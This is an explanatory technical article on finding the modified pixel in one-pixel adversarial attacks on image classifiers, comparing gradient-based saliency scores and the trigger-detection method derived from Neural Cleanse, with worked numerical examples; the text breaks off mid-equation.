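# Finding the modified pixel in an adversarial image with the classifier's gradients

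## What is a one-pixel attack, and what counts as finding the pixel?

A one-pixel attack changes the colour of a single pixel in an image so that an image classifier, a program that assigns labels such as "dog" or "ship" to pictures, gives it the wrong label. The altered image is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system fail. Most adversarial images differ from their originals by faint changes to many or all of their pixels, whereas a one-pixel attack alters only one pixel but can change it to any colour.

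Researchers have mostly studied the attack from the attacker's side. The reverse task is to find the changed pixel in an altered image. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2021) took up this task in *Detection Mechanisms of One-Pixel Attack*, where they proposed, among other things, a gradient-based method called trigger detection. The requirements for such a method depend on what a classifier computes and how attackers choose the pixel.

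### Images, classifiers and gradients

A colour image is an array of numbers. Each pixel has three, for the strength of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Much of the research on one-pixel attacks uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so it has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 numbers. Here $x$ stands for the whole array.

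A classifier is a function that takes $x$ and returns a score $z_k(x)$ for every possible label $k$. The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Scores can be any real numbers, and a final step, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$f_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The classifiers in this field are neural networks, which pass the array through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers inside those layers, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. In an attack, the original label $o$ is the one the classifier gave before the change, and the target label $t$ is the wrong one it gives afterwards. The margin, $z_t(x) - z_o(x)$, is negative for the untouched picture and positive after a successful attack.

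If one of the image's 3,072 numbers rises by a tiny amount, the target label's score rises or falls slightly. The ratio of the score's change to the number's change is the derivative of the score with respect to that number. The input gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each number in the image. A large entry means the score responds strongly to that number, and the entry's sign shows whether the number must rise or fall to raise the score. Computing the gradient takes one pass backwards through the network, from output to input, and requires the network's weights. Access to the weights is called white-box access. Someone with black-box access can only submit images and read the answers, so they cannot compute the gradient directly. A saliency map turns the gradient into a picture. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan,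 2016) describes a version in which each pixel's value is the largest of its three derivatives, ignoring their signs.

### The attack as a search problem

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, gave the attack its name and its standard form. The attacker looks for a change $e$ to the image that solves

$$\max_{e} \; f_t(x + e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|e\|_0 \le 1$$

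The expression $\|e\|_0$ counts the pixels at which $e$ differs from zero, so the constraint allows one changed pixel. That pixel can change by any amount within the range of colours an image can hold. The more common kind of attack can change every pixel, but the total length of $e$ has to stay small.

Su and colleagues describe the difference geometrically. An image of only three pixels, each with one grey value, is a point in three-dimensional space. An attack that makes small changes everywhere searches a small ball around that point, while a one-pixel attack searches three straight lines that cross at the point and run to the edges of the permitted range. The gradient at $x$ is a good guide inside the ball but may be a poor one far out along a line. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a November 2026 paper on attacks that change a handful of pixels, says such attacks are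 hard to evaluate partly because one permitted pixel change is not small and the gradient-based tools for small perturbations have no direct counterpart for these attacks.

Trying every possible change is no better. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes.

Su and colleagues used differential evolution instead, a general method that improves a population of guesses by recombining them. Each guess is a list of five numbers: the two coordinates of a pixel and the red, green and blue values to put there. The search starts with 400 guesses, whose positions are spread evenly at random over the image. In every round the algorithm makes a new guess to set against each old one. It picks three guesses at random from the population and adds half the difference between the second and the third to the first:

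$$g_{\text{new}} = g_{1} + 0.5\,(g_{2} - g_{3})$$

The differences are large while the population is scattered, so new guesses land far away, and the steps shrink as the population gathers around promising spots. The attacker applies the new guess to the image and runs the classifier to get the target label's probability. If that probability is higher than the old guess's, the new guess replaces the old one. The search ends after 100 rounds, or earlier if the target label's probability is high enough, which meant above 90% in one of the experiments.

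The attacker needs only the classifier's probabilities, not its gradients, so the method works just as well on a classifier that has no gradients. On the three CIFAR-10 networks in the main experiment, a search took between 12,400 and 20,000 runs of the classifier on average. The resulting changes moved each colour channel of the chosen pixel by an average of 123 to 145 steps, about half of the 255-step scale.

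### How often the attack worked

The 2017 paper's headline figure is 67.97%, the share of images that the attack could push into at least one wrong class, averaged over three convolutional networks (the standard design for image recognition at the time). The images came from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. That version contains rotated, blurred and otherwise degraded pictures, including some with random bad pixels. The experiment also included pictures that the networks had misclassified from the start. When Su and colleagues used only correctly classified pictures from the original test set, the rates fell by half or more.

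| Network | Attack, Kaggle CIFAR-10 | Attack, original CIFAR-10 | Random one-pixel changes, Kaggle CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional network | 68.71% | 22.60% | 49.70% |
| Network in Network | 71.66% | 35.20% | 41.72% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% | 15.57% |

Steering an image to one particular wrong label was much harder, succeeding in 3.41% to 5.63% of attempts on the original test set. Su and colleagues also attacked AlexNet, an older network, using 105 larger photographs (227 pixels square) from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. The attack worked on 16.04% of them, although it had the same search budget for images with fifty times as many pixels. The well-known figure of about 68% therefore describes the easiest of these settings. For clean pictures that the classifier gets right, the success rate is roughly a quarter to a third.

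These numbers are now out of date. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 studies from 2017 to 2026. The searches have become much faster. One later attack, OPPSLA, needs a third of the queries that differential evolution does, and another, RISOPA, runs up to 57 times faster but requires partial access to the model. The review does not rank the attacks by success rate because the studies used different images, networks and stopping rules.

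Morshed and colleagues consider the attack less dangerous in practice than the early papers suggested, and treat it mainly as a way to test how fragile a classifier is. An attacker has to set one pixel to an exact value and get it to the classifier intact, and ordinary steps such as compressing, resizing or denoising the image can weaken or erase the change. Morshed and colleagues also note that nearly all the evidence comes from convolutional networks, much of it on small images. None of the 32 studies measured whether vision transformers, a newer design that cuts an image into patches and processes them together, are more or less vulnerable. The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to a classifier built today, but they still matter for the defender's problem because the experiments on finding the pixel used the same kind of small image and network.

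### Detecting, localising and restoring

A defender against one-pixel attacks might have any of three goals, and papers in the field are imprecise about which one they address.

Detection means determining whether someone has altered an image. One approach, which Su and colleagues discuss, is to smooth the image or reduce its number of colours, classify it again, and compare the two results. For an unaltered image, they should be much the same. If they aren't, someone has probably altered the image, but the comparison doesn't show where.

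Localisation names the place. For a one-pixel attack that means giving the coordinates of the changed pixel.

Restoration tries to produce a picture that the classifier labels correctly again, and it can be done without the other two. *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks* covers spatial smoothing, added random noise and extra training images, which all act on the whole picture or on the training and don't single out a pixel. Other restoration methods first look for the spot to repair. In *Progressive Defense Against Adversarial Attacks for Deep Learning as a Service*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) search for the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive and then filter only those pixels, mainly to save computation. Morshed and colleagues give a success rate of 98.6% on CIFAR-10 for patch-selection denoising, the kind of repair that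 Chen, Xu and Han (2019) proposed in *Patch Selection Denoiser*.

A rate like that can't be compared with a localisation result, because a filter can restore the correct label without identifying the pixel the attacker changed. It might alter twenty pixels that happen to include the attacker's, or only a different pixel. A defender who does know which pixel was changed can replace it with the average of its neighbours, which usually gives an image very close to the original photograph.

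Wang, Cai and colleagues call their task "detection", but it is localisation. They assume that an attacker has altered every image in the set and try only to find the altered pixel. Their methods therefore cannot, on their own, identify the attacked images in a stream of mostly unaltered ones.

The natural measure of success is the localisation rate, the share of attacked images for which the method names the pixel that the attacker really changed. With $N$ attacked images, $p_i$ for the changed pixel in image $i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ for the method's answer, it is

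$$\text{localisation rate} = \frac{\text{number of images with } \hat{p}_i = p_i}{N}$$

If a method may return several pixels, an image counts as a success when the changed pixel is among them.

Any such rate should be compared with chance. A random guess at one pixel in a 32 by 32 image is right once in 1,024 tries, or 0.098% of the time, so even a localisation rate of a few per cent would be dozens of times better than chance. Five different guesses per image raise the chance level to 0.49%. On a 227 by 227 image, which has 51,529 pixels, a single guess is right only 0.002% of the time.

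Blind guessing is easy to beat without gradients, though, if the guesser knows roughly where attacks tend to fall. Vargas and Su (2019) found in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* that successful attacks on one network were mostly near the centre of the picture. If every attacked pixel lay in the central 16 by 16 square, someone who guessed only there would be right 0.39% of the time, four times the blind rate. The measure is also strict, because a method gets no credit for picking an adjacent pixel, even though the same colour change often still fools the classifier when applied there.

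### Why the pixel is hard to name

If the defender had a clean copy of the photograph, they could find the changed pixel simply by subtracting one image from the other. In practice, the defender has only the attacked image and the classifier. They know the target label, because the classifier now outputs it, but they don't know the original label or the pixel's original colour.

One sensible approach is to look for a pixel whose colour the defender can change to make the classifier switch to another label that fits the picture. The attacker's pixel always passes this test, since restoring its old colour recovers the original photograph exactly. Other pixels may pass as well. If ten pixels pass and the defender has no other way to tell them apart, the defender has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the attacker's pixel.

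There is good reason to expect that other pixels in the same image could also flip the label. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if some change to its colour makes the classifier wrong. When they gave extreme values to randomly chosen pixels in CIFAR-10 images, almost 80% of those pixels turned out to be critical. That number is inflated, because their strongest setting pushed pixels far outside the range of real colours. The random search in the table above is a fairer test. Su and colleagues tried 100 one-pixel changes on each image, choosing the position and colour at random. This flipped the label of more than 40% of the images on two of the three networks, but under 16% on VGG16, so how common critical pixels are varies a good deal between networks.

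Those experiments began with unmodified photographs. The label of an attacked image is probably easier to change. In the tests on the original CIFAR-10 set, the search stopped as soon as the target label's probability exceeded the original label's, and the classifier's average confidence in the wrong label was only 54% to 60%. An image like that lies just past the boundary between two labels, and changing any one of quite a few pixels could plausibly move it back across.

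Wang, Cai and colleagues point out a further difficulty. Attackers search with differential evolution, which starts from random guesses and ends with a pixel that works, but not necessarily the one that works best. A method that picks the pixel with the most influence on the classifier can therefore miss the pixel the attacker changed, even if it ranks influence correctly. Two runs of the attack on the same photograph, from different random starts, may well settle on different pixels, and a fixed ranking of that photograph's pixels could put only one of them first.

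## What can a gradient tell about a modified pixel?

A defender who has the attacked image and the classifier's weights can compute how strongly each pixel affects the classification of that image. The defender then has to infer the attacker's earlier change from these effects. A short derivation shows what the inference depends on.

### How far the margin falls

Let $x$ be the original photograph, $x'$ the attacked image and $m(x) = z_t(x) - z_o(x)$ the margin. Colour values run from 0 to 1 here instead of 0 to 255. Suppose the defender could give one pixel $i$ its old colour back and leave every other pixel as it is. The margin would fall by

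$$D_i = m(x') - m(x' \text{ with pixel } i \text{ restored})$$

If the attacker didn't change a pixel, its old colour is its present colour, so $D_i$ is zero. Restoring the colour of the modified pixel brings back the original photograph, so its $D_i$ equals $m(x') - m(x)$, which is positive because the attack moved the margin from below zero to above it. A defender who could compute $D_i$ for every pixel would therefore always find the modified one.

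Computing them takes the old colours, which the defender doesn't have. They can only guess a colour $r_i$ for each pixel, its reference value, and measure how far the margin falls when the pixel takes that colour:

$$D_i(r) = m(x') - m(x' \text{ with pixel } i \text{ set to } r_i)$$

The guessed colour rarely matches an untouched pixel's true colour, so untouched pixels no longer score zero. In a 32 by 32 image, the attacker's pixel must now score higher than 1,023 others to be identified.

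An exact answer takes one run of the classifier for every pixel. The gradient gives an approximate answer for all of them after a single backward pass. Write $g_{i,c}$ for the derivative of the margin with respect to colour channel $c$ of pixel $i$, computed at $x'$. Close to $x'$, the margin rises and falls almost in proportion to these slopes, so

$$m(x' \text{ with pixel } i \text{ set to } r_i) \approx m(x') + \sum_c g_{i,c}\,(r_{i,c} - x'_{i,c})$$

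and therefore

$$D_i(r) \approx \sum_c g_{i,c}\,(x'_{i,c} - r_{i,c})$$

This is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the slope stays constant. For many image networks it is exact over short distances, because they consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is linear, and so is its margin. The approximation can fail once the move from $x'$ to the reference colour switches a unit. A typical one-pixel change is about half the colour scale, so the move back is long and may switch many units.

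### Four ways to score a pixel

Researchers designed the following scores to explain why a classifier chose a label. A defender can also use any of them to rank the pixels and flag the top one as the most likely to have been modified.

Gradient magnitude leaves out the unknown colour change and keeps only the slope:

$$S_i^{\text{mag}} = \max_c |g_{i,c}|$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built saliency maps this way from the gradient of a single label's score. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance, and they argued that a network resembles a linear classifier near any one image. If a pixel has a high value in the map, a small change to it affects the score a lot.

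Ignoring the sign makes sense for a defender, who can't know whether the attacker made the pixel brighter or darker. There is also some evidence for it. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained networks to give one fixed label to any image containing a planted pattern, so they knew which pixels should score highest. Absolute values improved plain gradient scores on all three image collections. Taking the maximum over the channels is harder to justify. An attacker can change red, green and blue together, so the sum $\sum_c |g_{i,c}|$ better measures what one pixel can do. A pixel with slopes of 0.5 in all three channels can change the margin more than one with slopes of 0.6, 0 and 0, but the maximum ranks it lower.

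Gradient times difference is the first-order estimate derived above:

$$S_i^{\text{diff}} = \sum_c g_{i,c}\,(x'_{i,c} - r_{i,c})$$

The score should keep its sign, because a positive score means that moving the pixel to its reference value would lower the margin, as undoing an attack does. With a reference of zero, the formula becomes "gradient times input", which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes as a first-order approximation of the change in output when the input goes to zero.

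The map then depends on the reference value. Multiplying the gradient by the input makes that reference 0, so a pixel whose value is 0 never shows up, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*. If black is 0, the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background will not highlight the ball. It would also miss a pixel that an attacker had painted black. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows how arbitrary the zero point can be. It compares two handwritten-digit networks that give identical outputs, although one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from -1 to 0. Plain gradients gave the same map for both networks, whereas gradient times input gave different ones.

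Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed starting from a complete reference image $r$, usually a black one, and fading it in a straight line into the image under study:

$$S_i^{\text{IG}} = \sum_c (x'_{i,c} - r_{i,c}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_{i,c}}\big(r + \alpha(x' - r)\big)\, d\alpha$$

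In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They also proved that the scores of all pixels add up to $m(x') - m(r)$, the whole difference in $m$ between the two images, a property called completeness.

Integrated gradients would locate the modified pixel perfectly if the reference image were the original photograph, but the defender does not have that photograph. The original and attacked images differ only at that pixel, so every other pixel would receive zero and, by completeness, the modified pixel would receive the entire change in the margin.

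The theory behind the method doesn't help with choosing a reference, because none of the conditions used to justify the method refers to the colour a pixel had before someone changed it. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give new sets of conditions that only this method satisfies. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explores other paths, which keep completeness but may not treat interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers the case for the straight line strong, but adds that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path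 in advance.

SmoothGrad, from the paper by Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the image, each with its own random noise $\varepsilon_k$ of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$S_i^{\text{smooth}} = \max_c \left| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_{i,c}(x' + \varepsilon_k) \right|$$

Their reason for averaging was that slopes can fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They followed a single pixel's derivatives while adding noise too faint for a person to see, and the derivatives changed considerably although the label never did. Noise of 10% to 20% of the colour range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 noisy copies improved them little. They judged clarity by eye because they had no ground truth. For a defender, averaging over changes of 10% to 20% gives little information about how the classifier behaves when the pixel's value is half the colour scale away.

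### Which output to differentiate

All four formulas above use the margin. Computing its gradient requires the original label, which the defender doesn't know. Much of the work on saliency maps uses a single label's score or probability instead. This choice can change which pixel ranks first.

The first choice is which label's score to differentiate. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021), for example, maps one-pixel attacks separately for the true label and the wrong one. Neither label's score is enough on its own, because an attack can succeed by raising the target label's score, lowering the original label's, or both. If a pixel has no effect on $z_t$ but a slope of -3 on $z_o$, brightening it raises the margin $z_t - z_o$ as fast as a slope of 3 on $z_t$ would, but a gradient map of $z_t$ alone would leave that pixel blank.

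Single scores have a deeper problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) describe in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the image to every label's score leaves the probabilities and labels unchanged, because softmax cancels anything the scores share. But it changes each score's gradient by the gradient of the added function, which can be anything. For example, adding ten times the brightness of one corner pixel to all the scores could put that pixel at the top of every single-score map, although it has no more influence on any decision than before. The margin and its gradient don't change, because the added function cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

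Srinivas and Fleuret then had to explain why single-score maps of ordinary networks look sensible. They hypothesize that the scores also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and they report that training which improves this model improves the maps. If they are right, a single-score gradient partly reflects how typical the image is of its class, which is not what a defender wants to know.

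Probabilities don't have this defect, but they bring in the other labels. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the derivative of the softmax function. With a little rearrangement, it gives

$$\nabla f_t = f_t\,(1 - f_t)\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_{k \ne t} \alpha_k \nabla z_k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{f_k}{1 - f_t}$$

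The bracket compares the target label with a weighted average of its rivals, giving likelier rivals more weight. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) recommends this weighted contrast for explaining classifications. When the original label has nearly all the probability not assigned to the target label, $\alpha_o$ is close to one and the bracket is close to the gradient of the margin.

The factor in front of the bracket shrinks as the classifier's confidence increases. It is about 0.25 when the target label has a probability of 55%, which is typical after the one-pixel attacks on the original CIFAR-10 images, and about 0.001 at 99.9%. Since the factor is the same for every pixel, it doesn't affect a ranking by gradient magnitude, at least until the numbers become too small for the computer to represent accurately. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad add up gradients from many images,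 each with its own factor, so the factor can alter their rankings.

Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores to probabilities because they wanted to visualise one class, and a label's probability can rise when other labels' scores fall. A defender needs to account for those other scores, since an attack can work by lowering them. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated an experiment that shows the difference. They took nine networks trained on ImageNet and slightly changed the pixels of test images in the directions given by four kinds of gradient. Following the gradient of a single label's score mainly raised that score. Following the gradient of the label's margin over its strongest rival, or of the weighted contrast, raised the label's probability and the networks' accuracy.

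Comparing labels has a less clear advantage in tests of localisation. On their networks with planted patterns, Yang and colleagues found that both plain and integrated gradients located the pattern better with scores than with probabilities, though the gap narrowed as the number of classes grew. Lerma and Lucas, in contrast, recommend probabilities for integrated gradients on theoretical grounds. The weighted contrast matched the single score for integrated gradients but did worse for plain ones. These networks had learned to connect the pattern with the target label, so that label's score should be expected to respond to it. A one-pixel attacker exploits a weakness that nobody trained into the network, so the result may not carry over to one-pixel attacks.

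In theory, the margin is the natural choice because it avoids both the arbitrary common part of single scores and the shrinking factor of probabilities. The defender does not know the original label, but can use the runner-up, the label with the second-highest score, in its place. This is often a good guess when the attacker stops searching as soon as the target label overtakes the original one.

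### A worked example with four pixels

Take a picture of four grey pixels and a classifier with a linear margin:

$$m(x) = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 - 2x_4 - 3.2$$

The original image is (0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5). Its margin is $2.0 + 0.3 + 0.5 - 1.0 - 3.2 = -1.4$, so the classifier gives the original label. An attacker raises pixel 2 from 0.1 to 1.0. This adds $3 \times 0.9 = 2.7$ to the margin, which becomes +1.3, so the label flips.

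The gradient is the list of weights, (4, 3, 1, -2). Ranking the pixels by gradient magnitude wrongly puts pixel 1 first. It would put pixel 1 first in every image, whatever the attacker had done, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. SmoothGrad gives the same ranking because it averages identical gradients.

Gradient times difference, with mid-grey (0.5) as the reference for every pixel, gives $3 \times (1.0 - 0.5) = 1.5$ for pixel 2 and zero for the other three, so it correctly identifies pixel 2 as the modified pixel. For a linear margin, integrated gradients from the same reference give identical scores.

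That success depends a good deal on the numbers chosen. The three untouched pixels sit exactly at the reference value, so any nonzero slope at pixel 2 would have made it stand out. Suppose pixel 1 had been 0.9 all along, with the constant lowered from -3.2 to -4.8 to keep both margins the same. Pixel 1 would then score $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$, more than the attacked pixel's 1.5. A poor reference also causes errors. With white (1.0) as the reference in the original example, pixel 2 scores zero because the attacker painted it white, and pixel 4 comes first with a score of 1.0.

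The attacker could also have flipped the label by raising pixel 1 to 1.0 in the original image, which would have added 2.0 to the margin and brought it to +0.6. In the attacked image, setting pixel 1 to 0 lowers the margin from +1.3 to -0.7 and restores the original label, even though the attacker never changed pixel 1. A defender who tests pixels by changing them and watching the label would therefore flag both pixel 1 and the modified pixel.

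### When the slope is zero

Real networks are not linear, and a pixel whose effect levels off is especially awkward here. Suppose pixel 2 has no further effect once its value passes 0.6, so that $3x_2$ in the formula becomes $3\min(x_2, 0.6)$. The same attack still works, but only narrowly. Raising pixel 2 from 0.1 to 1.0 now adds 1.5 to the margin instead of 2.7, which leaves it at +0.1.

At its new value of 1.0, pixel 2 is well inside the flat part, where small changes to it don't affect the output, so its gradient is zero. Because of this saturation, neither simple score identifies the attacked pixel. Gradient magnitude now ranks pixel 2 last. Gradient times difference is zero for all four pixels, since pixel 2 has zero gradient and the other three are at the reference value.

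Integrated gradients do better because they rank the right pixel first. As pixel 2 goes from 0.5 to 1.0, the slope of the margin is 3 for the first fifth of the path and zero afterwards. The average slope is 0.6, so pixel 2 scores $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, and the other pixels score zero. The scores also satisfy completeness, since their sum of 0.3 equals the change in margin from -0.2 for the all-grey image to +0.1 for the attacked one.

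| Pixel | Gradient magnitude, linear | Gradient times difference, linear | Gradient magnitude, capped | Gradient times difference, capped | Integrated gradients, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (attacked) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

SmoothGrad helps little. With noise at 20% of the colour range, pixel 2 drops below 0.6 in roughly 2% of the noisy copies, so its average slope is about 0.07, compared with 4 for pixel 1. More noise would push pixel 2 below 0.6 more often, but it would also disturb the rest of the picture.

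Sundararajan and colleagues show the same problem with an even smaller example, the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at $x = 0$. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) shows the reverse error with an input that has no effect until it reaches 10. Just above 10 the output has hardly moved, yet gradient times input is slightly more than 10. In an attacked image, an untouched pixel just past such a threshold could score higher than the one the attacker changed.

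Integrated gradients can also miss the modified pixel, because they change all the pixels together while the attacker changed only one. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always smaller, so it receives the entire score and $x_2$ receives zero. Now suppose that an attacker had produced this input by raising $x_2$ from 0 to 3. That change alone raised the output from 0 to 1, yet $x_2$ still scores zero. The reference for $x_2$ was correct, but the reference for $x_1$ was 0 instead of its original value, 1. When inputs interact, a wrong reference for one can distort another's score.

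The capped example also shows that an attack ending just past the boundary can leave several candidates for the modified pixel. The margin is only +0.1, and changing any one of the four pixels can undo the attack. The margin becomes negative if we set pixel 1 or pixel 3 to 0, set pixel 4 to 1, or restore pixel 2.

### One image, two possible pasts

A better score can't remove all of these errors, because attacks on different pixels can produce the same image. In the linear example, the attacked image (0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5) came from an attack on pixel 2. But the original photograph could equally have been (0.1, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5), which has a margin of -0.3. Raising pixel 1 from 0.1 to 0.5 would then have flipped the label and produced the same attacked image.

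Two original images, each modified at a different pixel, can produce exactly the same image. If the classifier is also the same, every gradient is identical in both cases, and so is anything else computed from the image and the classifier. A deterministic method therefore gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in at least one. The gradient measures the classifier's sensitivity at the current image, which is compatible with several different past changes.

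To decide between them, the defender needs to know which original photograph is more plausible, and the reference value $r_i$ can help with this. If it comes from the neighbouring pixels, for instance, the difference $x'_i - r_i$ measures how far the pixel stands out from its surroundings, and the gradient measures how sensitive the classifier's output is to that pixel. Only the gradient uses the network's weights. When a score that combines the two finds the right pixel, the gradient may have contributed a lot, or almost nothing, as in the linear example, where the three untouched pixels dropped out because their difference was zero.

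### Attacks that use the same gradients

Present sensitivity is a better clue if the attacker used it too. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, devised an attack that chooses pixels from a saliency map of its own, now known as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. (The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.) Let $a_i$ be the derivative of the target label's output with respect to pixel $i$, and $b_i$ the sum of the derivatives of all the other labels' outputs. For an attacker who wants to brighten pixels, the map is

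$$S_i^{\text{JSMA}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i\,|b_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A pixel scores well if brightening it raises the classifier's output for the target label and lowers its output for the rest. The attack changes the highest-scoring pixels, recomputes the derivatives at the altered image, and repeats until the predicted label changes or it reaches the attacker's limit on changed pixels. It uses a second map, with the signs reversed, to find pixels to darken.

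If the outputs are probabilities, they add up to one, so when the target label's probability rises, the total for the other labels falls by the same amount. Then $b_i = -a_i$, and the score is the square of the target probability's derivative wherever that derivative is positive. An attacker's map and a defender's map of the same probability would rank those pixels identically if both were computed on the same image. With unnormalised scores, a pixel can meet one condition without the other, and Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels met both. They therefore searched for pairs, so that one pixel could make up for a small flaw in the other. On a network for handwritten digits, the pair search reached the chosen wrong label in 97.10% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of the 784.

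Searching through pairs is slow, and the original attack runs out of memory on ImageNet. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the full table of derivatives with two gradients, one for lowering the current label's score and one for raising the scores of the alternatives. This attack takes 2.9% of the original's computing time on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on CIFAR-100, and it can handle ImageNet. It counts any wrong label as a success, but it first tries to steer the image towards a few likely labels, whose number is about the square root of the number of classes.

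In the linear example, an attacker who followed the largest gradient would have brightened pixel 1, and a defender using gradient magnitude would have identified it correctly. The same method fails against the attacker who chose pixel 2. In a real network, it is less reliable even against an attacker who follows gradients, because the attacker computes them before the change and the defender computes them after it, when the pixel may already have saturated. The standard one-pixel attack searches without gradients, so it may well change a pixel whose gradient was never among the largest.

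## How does trigger detection search for the pixel?

Trigger detection uses gradients to run an optimisation rather than to rank pixels in a saliency map. The optimisation searches for a colour change strong enough to make the classifier give images a chosen label. Wang, Cai and colleagues adapted it slightly from a method for finding backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that someone has trained into a network. A one-pixel attack works on a network nobody has tampered with, so it isn't obvious that the method should work here too.

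Trigger detection searches for an image's trigger, the pixel with the greatest effect on its classification. Attackers are expected to change this pixel more often than any other, so a defender who finds it has a good candidate for the modified pixel.

### Three steps and three equations

The method first treats one label as the possible target of the attack. An optimiser looks for a trigger that makes the classifier give this label to images of every other class. The method repeats the search for each remaining label, which produces ten potential triggers on CIFAR-10, and then compares their sizes. If one trigger is much smaller than the others, the method takes it to be the real one and its label to be the attacker's target.

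Inserting a trigger into an image is written as

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = x' \qquad (1)$$

Here $x$ is an image from a set $X$ of clean images, $A$ is the function that inserts the trigger, and $x'$ is the result. The trigger's colours are in $\Delta$, and $m$ is a blending weight between 0 and 1. The function mixes the old colour with the new one:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m)\, x_{i,j,c} + m\, \Delta_{i,j,c} \qquad (2)$$

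The coordinates of the pixel are $i$ and $j$, and $c$ is the colour channel. A weight of 0 leaves the image unchanged, and a weight of 1 replaces the old colour with the trigger colour. If a channel has the value 100 and the trigger colour is 200, a weight of 0.3 gives 130.

For a target label $t$, the optimiser then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \text{Loss}\big(t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + m \quad \text{for all } x \in X \qquad (3)$$

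The classifier's probabilities for the altered image are $f(A(x, m, \Delta))$. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the target label's probability. It is 4.6 when that probability is 1%, 0.6 when it is 55%, and near zero when it is close to 100%. The second term, $m$, penalises strong changes, so the optimiser searches for a weak change that still produces the target label.

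Gradients come in because the optimiser improves $m$ and $\Delta$ in small steps. For a trigger at a single pixel, the chain rule gives the effect of the weight on the loss:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{Loss}}{\partial m} = \sum_c \frac{\partial\, \text{Loss}}{\partial x'_{i,j,c}} \,(\Delta_{i,j,c} - x_{i,j,c})$$

This is gradient times difference again, with the trigger colour as the reference value. The optimiser recomputes this product after every step, so it can follow a changing slope, but it can still get stuck where the slope is zero. The derivative with respect to the colour $\Delta$ is the input gradient multiplied by the weight $m$. This derivative is zero at $m = 0$, so the search has to start with $m$ above zero.

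### Neural Cleanse, the source of the method

The steps and equations closely follow those in *Neural Cleanse*, a paper by a different group (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) on how to check whether a network trained by somebody else contains a backdoor. In backdoor research, a trigger is a pattern that makes the network give the same label to any image containing it. For example, an attacker who controls the training can stamp a small white square on some training images and change their labels to a chosen target label. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly, but it gives the target label to almost any image with the white square.

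Neural Cleanse has a separate blending weight for every pixel. Together these weights form a mask:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Its optimiser minimises

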